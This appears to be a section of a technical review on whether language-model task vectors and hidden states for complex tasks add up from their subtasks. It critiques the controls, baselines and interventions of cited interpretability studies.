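| Comparison | No shared task component | Exact sum |
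|---|---|---|
| Same token, no centring | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Different tokens, no centring | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Same token, minus the average over all tokens | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Different tokens, minus the average over all tokens | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Same token, minus the token's own average | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Only the last row clearly separates the two cases for the same token. The exact sum gives 0.71 rather than 1 because the colour prompt contains c while the colour-size prompt contains c + s.

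Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, similarly divide representations into an average for each vocabulary entry and a part that comes from the context. They also predict each attention head's average output and subtract it from the actual output. For in-context learning tasks, the differences work as task vectors about as well as vectors from heads that researchers select by intervening on the model. Removing averages can therefore leave the task information intact, at least in attention head outputs.

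The text used to compute the average determines what subtracting it removes. If the average for "red" comes from ordinary text, subtracting it leaves in everything the test prompts share, such as their arrows and yes-or-no answers. If it comes only from prompts about colour, subtracting it removes the colour effect. A better average would come from prompts with the same layout and many different tasks.

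Standardisation, which Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, centres each dimension and then divides it by its standard deviation. Unlike centring alone, this keeps dimensions with widely varying values from dominating the similarity.

Centring can also create patterns. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after their own mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine similarity is −1/(K−1). For nine tokens this is −0.125, whatever the model has learned. For two vectors it is −1, so centring the atomic and complex states of "red" on their own mean would always make them point in opposite directions.

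### Controls for a token-level test

A token-level test of additivity needs several controls, which address different weaknesses:

- The same token in an unrelated task. "Red" could appear in prompts with the usual layout whose examples ask for the number of letters in a word. If its similarity to "red" in the colour-size prompt is still 0.9, the original result is no evidence of a shared colour component.
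- Subtraction of the token's average. This removes the common part and the token's identity, so that the comparison concerns the effect of the context.
- Shuffled pairings. The researcher predicts the colour-size state from the colour and size effects, and then repeats the prediction with wrongly assigned effects, such as those of shape and material. Only the advantage of the correct pairing is evidence for the claim.
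- Prediction of held-out combinations. With five subtasks, there are five single tasks and ten pairs. A baseline and five effects, estimated from the single tasks and nine of the pairs, should predict the tenth pair. The last token of the prompt would be suitable for this, because it appears in every prompt and the task vectors come from it.
- A measure of the remainder. The researcher computes r from four prompts (colour, size, both and neither) and compares its length with that of c + s.

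The last control is necessary even if the test compares an actual sum with the complex state. In the first model, the common and identity parts have squared lengths 3 and 6. Suppose c and s each have squared length 1, and r is perpendicular to the rest with squared length 2. Then r is as long as c + s, yet the cosine similarity between the additive prediction and the true state is still 11/√(11 × 13) ≈ 0.92.

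### Predicting held-out combinations of concepts

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) combined held-out predictions with shuffled pairings. They used 2,458 sentences from task-oriented dialogues, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark has the labels location, theatre name and genre. The sentences covered 90 combinations of concepts, and for each combination they averaged the embeddings of all its sentences.

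They then left out one combination at a time and fitted a vector for each concept by solving

A X = U

Each row of A represents a combination and has a 1 for every concept in that combination, U holds the averaged embeddings, and X holds the unknown concept vectors. The prediction for the missing combination is the sum of its concepts' vectors. The baseline repeats the procedure 100 times with shuffled concept labels. The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the actual embedding was among the five closest to the prediction.

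| Embeddings | Cosine: real labels | Cosine: shuffled labels | In closest five: real labels | In closest five: shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The real labels clearly do better in all three cases. The Llama embeddings have the highest cosine similarity but the lowest retrieval rate. Shuffled labels still reach a similarity of 0.82 with them, so most of the similarity is unrelated to the concepts. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.78, the component of the real embedding perpendicular to the prediction is about 63% of the embedding's length.

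These results support the view that the sum approximates the whole vector, but only for averaged sentence embeddings. The researchers computed each SBERT and Llama sentence embedding by averaging the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, which already involves summing them. If each concept has its own words in the sentence, the average will be roughly additive even if the model never combines the concepts.

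Two results suggest that this effect is large. In SBERT, the actual embedding was among the closest five 59% of the time at the embedding layer, before attention had mixed any information between tokens. The rate was also 59% at the last layer and never rose above 66%. Guo and colleagues also tested BERT at different stages of training, using the hidden state of a special token that stands for the sentence. Before any training, real and shuffled labels gave almost identical cosine similarities (0.9884 and 0.9882), which they take to mean that the embeddings do not capture conceptual relationships. Yet the retrieval rate was already 44%, compared with 4% for shuffled labels, and it was again 44% after a million training steps. An untrained network has learned nothing about locations or genres, but its vectors still reflect which words it received, and sentences about the same concepts share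 words.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Between SBERT's second-to-last and last layers, the cosine similarity for real labels fell from 0.94 to 0.78, which Guo and colleagues describe as an abrupt drop in compositional generalisation. The similarity for shuffled labels fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the real labels grew from 0.11 to 0.29. When Guo and colleagues divided this advantage by the largest possible advantage, the result fell from 0.66 to 0.56.

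### Questions as sums of sub-questions

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested combinations that more closely resemble complex tasks. They generated questions about the directions, distances and borders between UK electoral wards. For example, "Is X west of Y and bordering Y?" combines "Is X west of Y?" with "Does X border Y?". At each layer of eight language models, they averaged the hidden states of each question's tokens to get its embedding, then computed the cosine similarity between the composite question's embedding and the sum of its sub-questions' embeddings.

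The sum matched the composite question better for two concepts than for three. The three Mistral models had the lowest and most variable similarities, while the four Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Radouane and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a compositional structure, apart from the Mistral family.

However, they describe neither centring nor a shuffled baseline for these similarities. The composite question and its sub-questions name the same two places and share most of their other words, so their embeddings should be similar even if the model does not combine the relations. A useful control would keep X and Y but replace one sub-question with one about a different relation.

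Averaging over tokens inflates the similarities further. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each hidden state as a common vector plus independent noise. For averages over m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is then approximately

cos ≈ 1 / (√(1 + k/m) × √(1 + k/n))

where k is the average squared length of the noise divided by that of the common vector. If k = 2, two single tokens have a similarity of 0.33, but two averages over twenty tokens each have a similarity of 0.91. The noise largely cancels out, while the common vector remains. Centring should therefore matter more for averages, and there is some evidence that it does. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), subtracting each layer's mean changed a measure of which hidden states are close to each other across languages.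 The change was at most 0.010 for individual words, but up to 0.127 for averages over sentences.

Three concepts gave lower similarities than two, which the common vector does not explain. A sum of three sub-questions covers more tokens, so the noise should cancel more completely and the similarity should rise. The decline may mean that additivity really fails, but it could also come from the wording. The sum counts X once for every sub-question, while the composite question may name it only once, and this mismatch grows with the number of concepts.

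Radouane and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct answers from the averaged embeddings, and correlated the probes' predictions for the composite embeddings with those for the summed embeddings. For yes-or-no questions, the correlations were 0.58 to 0.80 in the Qwen3 and Llama models and 0.05 to 0.23 in the Mistral models. For multiple-choice questions, they were 0.72 to 0.86 in the Qwen3 and Llama models and 0.44 to 0.51 in the Mistral models. But the multiple-choice probes were right only 34 to 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The high correlations for these questions therefore show that the probes make similar predictions from the two embeddings, though most of those predictions are wrong.

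Other probes identified which concepts a question contained. On a random test set, they were right more than 99.9% of the time in the Qwen3 and Llama models, compared with 53 to 58% in the Mistral models. The low Mistral scores are surprising because a probe only needs to detect words in the question, such as "west" and "far". The cause may be a problem with training the probes on Mistral's hidden states rather than a lack of concepts in those states. But that would not explain Mistral's low cosine similarities, which involve no probes.

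The study gives good evidence that a linear probe can recover the parts from the whole in most of the models, which is the weakest reading of the claim. The cosine similarities are only weak evidence that the sum approximates the whole. The researchers trained the probes that make the predictions, so the predictions do not show whether the language models use the sum.

### When two subwords add up to a word

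Some words exist in a model's vocabulary both whole and in pieces. For example, "limit" can also be split into "li" and "mit". Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used 3,432 such words to test whether the vectors of two pieces add up to the vector of the word. They fed the word and each piece to the model separately and added the vectors of the pieces.

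Before comparing the sums with the whole-word vectors, they used 2,745 of the words to find the rotation (strictly, the orthogonal transformation, which can include a reflection) that best mapped the sums onto those vectors. They then rotated the sums for the other 687 words and counted how often the closest whole-word vector was the right one. Adding the pieces' vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference, in all six models and at every layer.

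The models differed considerably in how long the match lasted:

- In Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, it remained strong into the later layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it was good in the early layers and weakened in the later ones.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was moderate at the embedding layer and almost disappeared after that.

The versions of these models without instruction tuning showed the same patterns, so the differences probably arise during pre-training. The match was also better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", than for words without them, as expected if addition reflects meaning as well as spelling.

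When Peng and colleagues fed both pieces to each model together, the match improved in every model and became strong in the middle layers of the Llama models. This is weaker evidence for addition, because the second piece can now receive information from the first through attention. The hidden state of "mit" might already represent the whole word "limit" before the two vectors are added. Peng and colleagues do not report how well the second piece's state matches the word on its own, which would test this.

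The held-out words make it unlikely that the rotation memorised the answers. But a match after rotation shows only that the sums are arranged relative to one another much as the words are. This is weaker than the claim that the sum approximates the whole vector, because rotation changes the directions of the sums while preserving the distances and angles among them. An injected vector has to point in the right direction without being rotated first.

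Peng and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell whether a word was a root, a word with no smaller meaningful parts. When given the sums of separately processed pieces, it reached a weighted F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 80% in all six models, compared with about 56% for a random baseline. The six include the Llama models, in which the sums hardly matched the whole-word vectors beyond the embedding layer. A sum can therefore preserve information about a word that a linear classifier can read, even when it poorly matches the word's own vector.

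## Interventions in language models: combined, mixed and sequential tasks

Only interventions can show whether a model uses a sum of subtask components, and the sum's expected effect depends on how the tasks combine. A request for a haiku in the style of Yoda requires both subtasks at once, while a prompt that mixes translation examples with arithmetic examples requires one or the other. A request for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym requires two steps in sequence, which is harder to reconcile with addition because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum.

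### A persona and a task at once

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that ask a model to play a role while doing a task. The experiment compares the hidden states from four prompts, for example:

| Prompt | Persona | Task | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A thoughtful person | Advise someone on a difficult decision | h(neither) |
| Persona only | Yoda | Advise someone on a difficult decision | h(persona) |
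| Task only | A thoughtful person | Write a haiku about Monday mornings | h(task) |
| Both | Yoda | Write a haiku about Monday mornings | h(both) |

The persona effect is p = h(persona) − h(neither), and the task effect is t = h(task) − h(neither). The interaction term r has the same form as for colour and size:

r = h(both) − h(persona) − h(task) + h(neither)

If r is zero, the state for the full prompt equals the additive prediction:

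h(neither) + p + t = h(persona) + h(task) − h(neither)

Unlike the plain sums of Shi and colleagues, this prediction counts the baseline only once.

To test the prediction, Xu ran a model on the full prompt and let it generate ten tokens. In a second run, Xu replaced the hidden state at one token position and one layer with the additive prediction, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the ten tokens changed. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single token it is

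D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability of token x in the normal run, Q(x) is its probability in the altered run, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities. If the normal run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered run gives them 0.5 each, it is about 0.37.

Xu used two sets of prompts. The first paired four famous names with three tasks (12 combinations), and the second paired eight personas, described at length, with six tasks (48 combinations). The table shows the median divergences in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model.

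| Personas and position | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| Names, first generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | – |
| Long descriptions, last prompt token | – | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| Long descriptions, first generated token | – | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |

In two small Qwen2.5 models, the medians reported for the famous names were all 0.12 or lower. Xu concludes that persona and task combine additively in the early and middle layers, close to where the answer begins.

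The sum p + t also matches the true combined effect fairly well in direction. At layer 14 of Gemma, their cosine similarity was 0.874 for the famous names. Xu had already subtracted the baseline, so the states' shared content does not inflate this figure. Still, a cosine of 0.874 means the interaction term is at least √(1 − 0.874²) ≈ 49% as long as the combined effect. For the long descriptions, the cosine was 0.818, so the minimum is about 58%.

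Xu acknowledges that the interaction term can be long even when the substitution hardly changes the output. One suggested explanation is that the next layer rescales its input, which would remove some of the difference in length between the prediction and the true state. Xu did not test this, and rescaling could not remove a difference in direction.

### What a low divergence at an early layer means

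The divergence of 0.0004 at layer 6 may not be strong evidence for additivity, because Xu replaced the state of only one token and left the rest of the prompt, including the words "As Yoda", in place. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so about twenty more layers could use attention to read the persona and the task from the earlier tokens. If the last token contained almost nothing about either at layer 6, then p, t and r would all be close to zero. The additive prediction would then be almost perfect, but so would any other combination of the four states.

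Rereading could also explain why the divergence rises with depth. At layer 18, few layers remain to correct an error in the last token's state, so the same error has a larger effect. The rise from 0.0004 to 1.371 may mean that the state matters more in later layers, rather than that the effects of persona and task become less additive.

The control that would tell is to put the baseline state, h(neither), into the full prompt at the same position and layer. The useful quantity is then the share of the resulting damage that the additive prediction avoids:

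1 − D(additive) / D(baseline)

If the baseline state gave a divergence of 0.0005 at layer 6, the additive prediction would avoid only 20% of the damage, which would be little evidence for additivity. With a baseline divergence of 0.5, it would avoid more than 99.9%, an impressive result. Repeating the test with h(persona) and h(task) separately would show whether the prediction needs both effects. Xu does not report any of these substitutions.

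The closest thing to such a control is a test of longer answers. For each long description, Xu listed words that the persona might use, such as "symptoms" for a doctor, and checked whether any of them appeared in the next 80 tokens. All the interventions were at layer 14, on the last prompt token.

| Condition | Answers with at least one persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 |
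| Additive prediction substituted | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| Task alone, no persona text | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona effect from the true state did no more harm than replacing that state with the additive prediction. The persona words evidently came from the model's attention to the persona text, as Xu notes, so this test cannot show that the additive prediction supplied them. The question remains open for the next few tokens, because Xu reports no KL divergence for the subtraction.

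### Replacing the persona text with a vector

Xu also substituted the additive prediction into a prompt that kept the task but replaced the long persona with "a thoughtful person", so that the model could not reread the original persona text. This is the task-only prompt, so its last token already has the state h(task), and the substitution adds the persona effect p.

Substituting the additive prediction only slightly reduced the divergence from the answers to the full prompt. The median divergence was 3.05 without any intervention and 2.84 with the prediction substituted at layer 14. Substituting it at several layers lowered the median to 2.81 at best, and with seven or nine layers it returned to about 3.0.

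However, this failure comes mainly from using one vector at one token position. When Xu substituted the true state from the full prompt, h(both), the divergence fell only to 2.64. The additive prediction achieved about half of the small improvement possible at this site. When a whole sentence describes a persona, the model can attend to many hidden states, and a single state cannot replace them all, whether or not it is a sum.

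An interaction term may also depend heavily on the prompts used to measure it. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, found this for task vectors in the original sense of changes to a model's weights. They added the weight changes for two tasks and measured how much the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. The interaction was about six points on code prompts but absent on maths prompts. Putting the same code prompts into the instruction template used in training reduced it from 6.9 points to 0.3. This result does not carry over directly to hidden states, but Xu's prompts all share one format, as do those of Shi and colleagues, so their results may also depend on the format.

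### Prompts that mix examples of several tasks

Xiong and colleagues showed in 2024 that models given mixed prompts divide their output probability among the tasks. They also examined what happens to the task vectors.

Task vectors were extracted from Llama-3 8B using prompts with different proportions of examples from each task, then projected onto two axes chosen to separate the tasks. With examples of two tasks, the vectors lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. With equal numbers of examples of three tasks, they lay near the middle of the three single-task vectors. This suggests that a mixed prompt produces something like a weighted average of task vectors, although two axes show only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

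Xiong and colleagues then made such averages themselves:

v(λ) = λ v₁ + (1 − λ) v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for two tasks and λ is a number between 0 and 1. In one pair of tasks, the model had to copy either the first or the second number in queries such as "43@18=". When the researchers substituted v(λ) for a hidden state on a prompt without examples, the model divided its probability between the two answers in proportions that shifted with λ. Compared with real mixed prompts, the averaged vectors gave more probability to irrelevant outputs, and the answer probabilities followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging is enough to produce task superposition but does not fully explain it.

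A model can show task superposition without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to return one character from an eight-character string, using the same position for every example in a prompt. When they then gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth characters, it assigned each answer a probability of about 0.5.

Dividing probability between the answers to two subtasks differs from doing a task that needs both. Suppose a picture shows a small red ball and the query is "large red". The colour subtask gives "yes" and the size subtask gives "no". A mixture would divide its probability between "yes" and "no", but the correct answer for the complex task is "no".

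This difference may not be visible in the vectors. In the notation used for colour and size, the two task vectors are b + c and b + s. Their sum, 2b + c + s, is twice their average, b + (c + s)/2, so both point in the same direction. That direction could therefore make a model do either task or both, and we can only tell which by observing the model's behaviour.

Accuracy alone cannot always show whether a model judged both attributes or only one. Suppose each attribute matches the query in half of the pictures, independently of the other. A model that judged only one attribute, chosen at random each time, would be right whenever the two agree and half the time when they disagree, for an accuracy of 0.75. That is higher than the average of 0.67 for composed vectors on pairs of attributes in IDEFICS-8B. A clearer test would separately score the pictures in which exactly one attribute matches.

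Xiong and colleagues report that when a model mixes tasks, it usually continues with just one of them after the first generated token. They call this generation collapse.

Competing tasks can also weaken each other. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identified attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. When the examples fit more than one task, such as naming a product's maker or naming its country, models sometimes failed because these heads represented the intended task too weakly relative to a competing one. Strengthening the heads' outputs for the intended task corrected some of these failures. If something similar happens when researchers add two task vectors, each could reduce the other's effect, and a plain sum would not behave like two separate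 instructions.

In the same experiments, one attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words like "cities" for the task of naming a capital and words like "companies" for the task of naming a product's maker. Two tasks can thus use the same head for different content. This is another reason why the overlap in influential heads that Shi and colleagues found is weak evidence that two vectors work in the same way.

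### The argument from order

Some tasks have to happen in a particular order. Adding 1 to 3 and then doubling gives 8, while doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7. Vector addition ignores this:

v(add 1) + v(double) = v(double) + v(add 1)

Suppose a researcher injects this sum into a prompt with the query "3 →". The composed vector, the query and the model's weights are the same whichever order is intended, so the output probabilities must be too. The model may answer 7 or 8, but the composed vector can produce the correct answer for at most one of the two orders.

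This argument rules out only the general claim that the sum of two fixed task vectors determines every task built from them. It does not apply to colour and size, because an object is large and red regardless of which attribute the model checks first. It also does not apply to some two-step tasks, such as taking the antonym of "fast" and capitalising it, which gives "Slow" in either order.

Different layers might apply the parts in turn. The hidden state could contain the sum of both vectors, with an earlier layer applying "add 1" and a later layer applying "double", so that the order of the layers determines the order of the steps. This could work for "add 1, then double", but "double, then add 1" would need something else, because the sum is the same and the layers have a fixed order.

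A model could handle both orders of two operations and still represent the complex task as a sum if it had a different vector for each operation in each position, such as "double first" and "double second". With five operations, ten such vectors would cover all twenty ordered pairs of different operations. However, these would not be the vectors that researchers obtain from prompts for a single operation. A researcher could instead inject the vectors for the two operations at different layers, but the intervention would then no longer use a single composed vector.

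### Masking examples in two-step tasks

The reply about layers holds only if the parts of a task take effect at different depths. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, found evidence for this on 15 two-step tasks. In one, the prompt gives pairs such as "fast → Slow", and the model has to find the antonym and capitalise it. The prompts contain only inputs and final answers, not intermediate steps such as "slow".

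They tested four models with between three and eight billion parameters, using five examples per prompt. From a chosen layer onwards, they stopped the model from attending to the examples. A model masked from the first layer could not learn the task from the examples, while one masked only from a very late layer had already obtained all the information it needed.

When the masking started at layers in between, the models often gave the answer to only one of the steps, such as "slow". When it started a few layers later, they mostly gave the full answer, "Slow". As the starting layer gets later, accuracy for the intermediate answer falls and accuracy for the final answer rises, so the two lines form an X when plotted. Yang and colleagues infer that the model picks up the two subtasks at different depths.

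They also repeated the masking on a set of 69 more realistic prompts, each combining an instruction with several constraints. In this test, they hid only the constraints, and a second language model scored how well the answers met them. Scores for the output format rose sharply between layers 17 and 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while those for tone and required content rose more gradually.

### How much of each subtask a complex task's vector contains

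Yang and colleagues also looked for the subtasks in the vectors themselves. They averaged the last token's hidden states over 100 prompts for a two-step task, substituted the average into prompts for just one of the subtasks without examples, and calculated

strength = (accuracy with the vector − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

A strength of 1 means the vector works as well as examples of the subtask itself, and 0 means it does not help. For each subtask, they used the layer that gave the best result. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

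| Two-step task | Strength of the first subtask | Strength of the second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Landmark's country, then French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Last item in a list, then country's capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last item in a list, then capitalise | 0.44 | 0.99 |

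Yang and colleagues report an average strength of 0.66 for six representative tasks. Over all 15 tasks, the average for this model is about 0.60. Neither average describes a typical subtask, because in each task one of the two subtasks has a strength between 0.88 and 1.01 and the other between 0.01 and 0.49. The stronger subtasks average 0.95 and the weaker ones 0.25.

These scores may not show that the vector contains one subtask and little of the other, because a vector that contained both perfectly would get a low score for each unless the scoring ignored capital letters. If a vector for "antonym, then capitalise" worked perfectly, the model would turn "fast" into "Slow". The correct answer is "slow" for the antonym subtask and "Fast" for the capitalising subtask, so "Slow" would be marked wrong for both.

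The tasks that begin by selecting an item from a list have the same problem in reverse. In tests of the second subtask, such as naming a country's capital, the input is just one country. Selecting the last item of a one-item list returns that item, so a model that does both steps still gets the right answer. This may be why the second subtask has a strength of at least 0.94 in all six tasks of this kind. The scores for selecting the item are low, as we would expect if the model went on to do the second step.

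In the other nine tasks, the first subtask scored at least 0.88, which suggests that the vectors made the model do only that step. This fits the masking results. Since each subtask has its own best layer, the high score may come from a layer where the model has picked up the first subtask but not the second.

Yang and colleagues did not add or subtract task vectors, so their experiments do not test additivity directly. A direct test would start from the vector for "antonym, then capitalise", subtract the effect of capitalising, and check whether the model gives antonyms in lower case. Subtracting the effect of finding antonyms at the same layer should instead leave a vector that makes the model turn "fast" into "Fast".

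### When an intermediate result appears

A model could pick up two instructions at different depths without carrying them out one after the other. To study the execution, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely. The intermediate answer ranked highly in the middle layers, and the final answer ranked above it a few layers later. They describe this pattern as consistent across their tasks.

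Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, got more mixed results with the same method. They tested 18 two-step tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and focused on cases that Llama 3 (3B) solved correctly. When the task was to give a word's antonym in Spanish, the English antonym clearly appeared before the Spanish answer. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became visible, although the model produced the right year.

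For each example, Khandelwal and Pavlick took the highest reciprocal rank of an intermediate result at any layer, which is 1 if the result ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The intermediate signal was usually either weak or strong, with 82% of examples scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Its strength could also differ between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and then doubling the sum, and adding 100 and then doubling the sum.

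Khandelwal and Pavlick found a good predictor of these differences. For each task, they fitted a single vector that, when added to the embedding of the input, should give the vector that the output layer associates with the answer. The better this worked, the weaker the signs of an intermediate result were, and the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in the strength of those signs across tasks.

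A person and a model may divide a task into different atomic subtasks. A person might divide "film to director's birth year" into two steps, but the model may have learned it in training as a single association. In that case, there is no particular reason to expect its task vector to be the sum of the vectors for "director" and "birth year". If additivity fails on such a task, the reason could just be that the researcher divided it into parts that the model does not use.

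The model may have computed an intermediate result, such as the director's name, even when the logit lens does not show it, because the lens detects only information stored in the form that the output layer reads. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a different decoding method and found similar patterns, but a weaker link with the single-vector fit (30% of the variation).

They also tested whether the visible results affect the model's output. While the model was translating one word's antonym into Spanish, they inserted a hidden state from a run in which it was translating a second word's antonym into German. This raised the model's preference for the Spanish translation of the second word's antonym, so the inserted state evidently carried that antonym, and the later layers translated it into Spanish. The insertion raised the preference for the German translation about as much,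 which means the state also contained either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

These experiments support the reply that layers can apply parts in turn, at least for some tasks, but they do not show that the instructions form a sum. The visible word "slow" is the result of finding an antonym, not the instruction to find one, and a model could compute that result in the middle layers however it combines the instructions.

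A model that can do each step separately can still fail when the steps are combined. Khandelwal and Pavlick selected test cases in which Llama 3 (3B) solved every step separately. Depending on the task, the model still failed on the combination in 20 to 100% of these cases, even with ten examples of the combined task in the prompt.

### Different vectors at different tokens

The parts of a complex task may also concern different pieces of a longer answer, in which case the model does not need to hold them all at one token. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) created 3,096 tasks from a dataset of instructions and tested task vectors on Llama-3-8B. A second language model scored the answers because many of the tasks have no single correct answer.

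Task vectors worked best around layer 15 but were far less reliable than examples in the prompt. They succeeded on tasks such as rewriting a sentence as a command, where "It's crucial to save water" became "Save water." When the task was to categorise a banana, a pen and a shark, the task vector only made the model list the three words in different orders, while examples in the prompt led it to label each one. The model consistently scored higher for giving the right kind of answer than for giving a correct one.

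Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that complex tasks rely on several vectors for specific subtasks. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment with one artificial task and 100 prompts, not from the 3,096 tasks. The language model had to read a description of a car and write the car's colour, city and model, in that order and in a fixed format. They compared a single vector, inserted at the arrow before the answer, with a series of vectors inserted throughout the answer. They took each vector in the series from the corresponding position in an earlier example, such as the punctuation just before the colour.

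| Next token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | A vector at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The figures are average probabilities of the correct token. The single vector at the arrow made practically no difference, but the vectors at individual positions helped in every case. The comparison favours the vectors at individual positions because each acts directly on the token that the researchers then score, while the single vector can affect these tokens only through attention.

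The result shows that the information the model uses for "write the colour" and "write the city" can be at different tokens. The additive claim instead concerns several subtasks in one hidden state. The result does not contradict that claim for tasks such as judging colour and size, where the model gives a single "yes" or "no" and has to combine both judgements before the first word of the answer.

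Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar division in chains of tasks. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and reproduced the main findings in Qwen3 models. In some prompts, the model had to apply a different task to each of several words and separate the answers with commas. The researchers took the hidden state at the colon just before the answer and substituted it into a prompt without examples.

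The models then performed the first subtask but generally not the later ones. Vectors for the later subtasks formed at the commas, shortly before the model needed them. Substituting only the comma states did not fully restore the later subtasks either, and Li and colleagues suspect that the information is spread over the colon and the commas. When the model had to repeat one task or rearrange a whole list, a single vector at the colon sometimes supported the entire answer. Whether one vector can do this therefore depends less on how many answers the model must give than on whether the subtasks are independent of each other.

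Counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words were difficult tasks to transfer, even though the answer was only a number. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models counted much more accurately, but task vectors from those prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three Gemma models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track a changing state, a process that may not fit into one vector at one token. Replacing the whole hidden state may also have erased something that earlier layers had computed, although adding function vectors, as Todd and colleagues did, did not solve the problem.

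Li and colleagues also show that the readings of the additive claim can differ widely. They trained linear probes to tell 14 simple tasks apart from the hidden states of tokens that every prompt shares, such as "Q", "A" and the colons, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate at all of these tokens. But when they substituted the same tokens' states into prompts without examples, usually only the state of the colon before the answer made the model do the task. A hidden state can thus contain easily readable information about a task without being able to make the model perform it.

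The models also formed slightly different vectors for the same task in different settings. The vector for finding an antonym as the only task was similar to, but distinguishable from, the vector for finding an antonym as the first task in a chain, although both made the model give the same answers. Additivity predicts such a difference, because the vector for the chain should also contain the effects of the later subtasks. It also predicts that adding a particular later subtask should shift the vector by the same amount whatever the first subtask is. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they note that some of the difference may come from the words in the longer prompts.

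## The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis gave researchers a reason to try adding task vectors. It holds that a model encodes concepts as directions and that a hidden state is a weighted sum of those directions. If that is right and tasks behave like other concepts, the state for a complex task should contain a component for each subtask. However, most versions of the hypothesis do not imply that a complex task's representation is the sum of its subtasks' representations.

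### From word analogies to a formal definition

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found a regularity in the word vectors of recurrent language models, an older type of network:

v(king) − v(queen) ≈ v(man) − v(woman)

Adding a single "male to female" vector turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". How often such analogies work depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

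The current name spread after Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. A feature here is any property of the input, such as its language or sentiment. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) distinguished three things researchers meant by "linear". It could mean that the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman" all lie along one direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output. They defined a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, and proved that a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, unifies all three meanings. Under this rule, concepts that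 can vary independently, such as male versus female and English versus French, have perpendicular directions. Experiments with LLaMA-2 supported the theory.

The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where the theory does not predict it.

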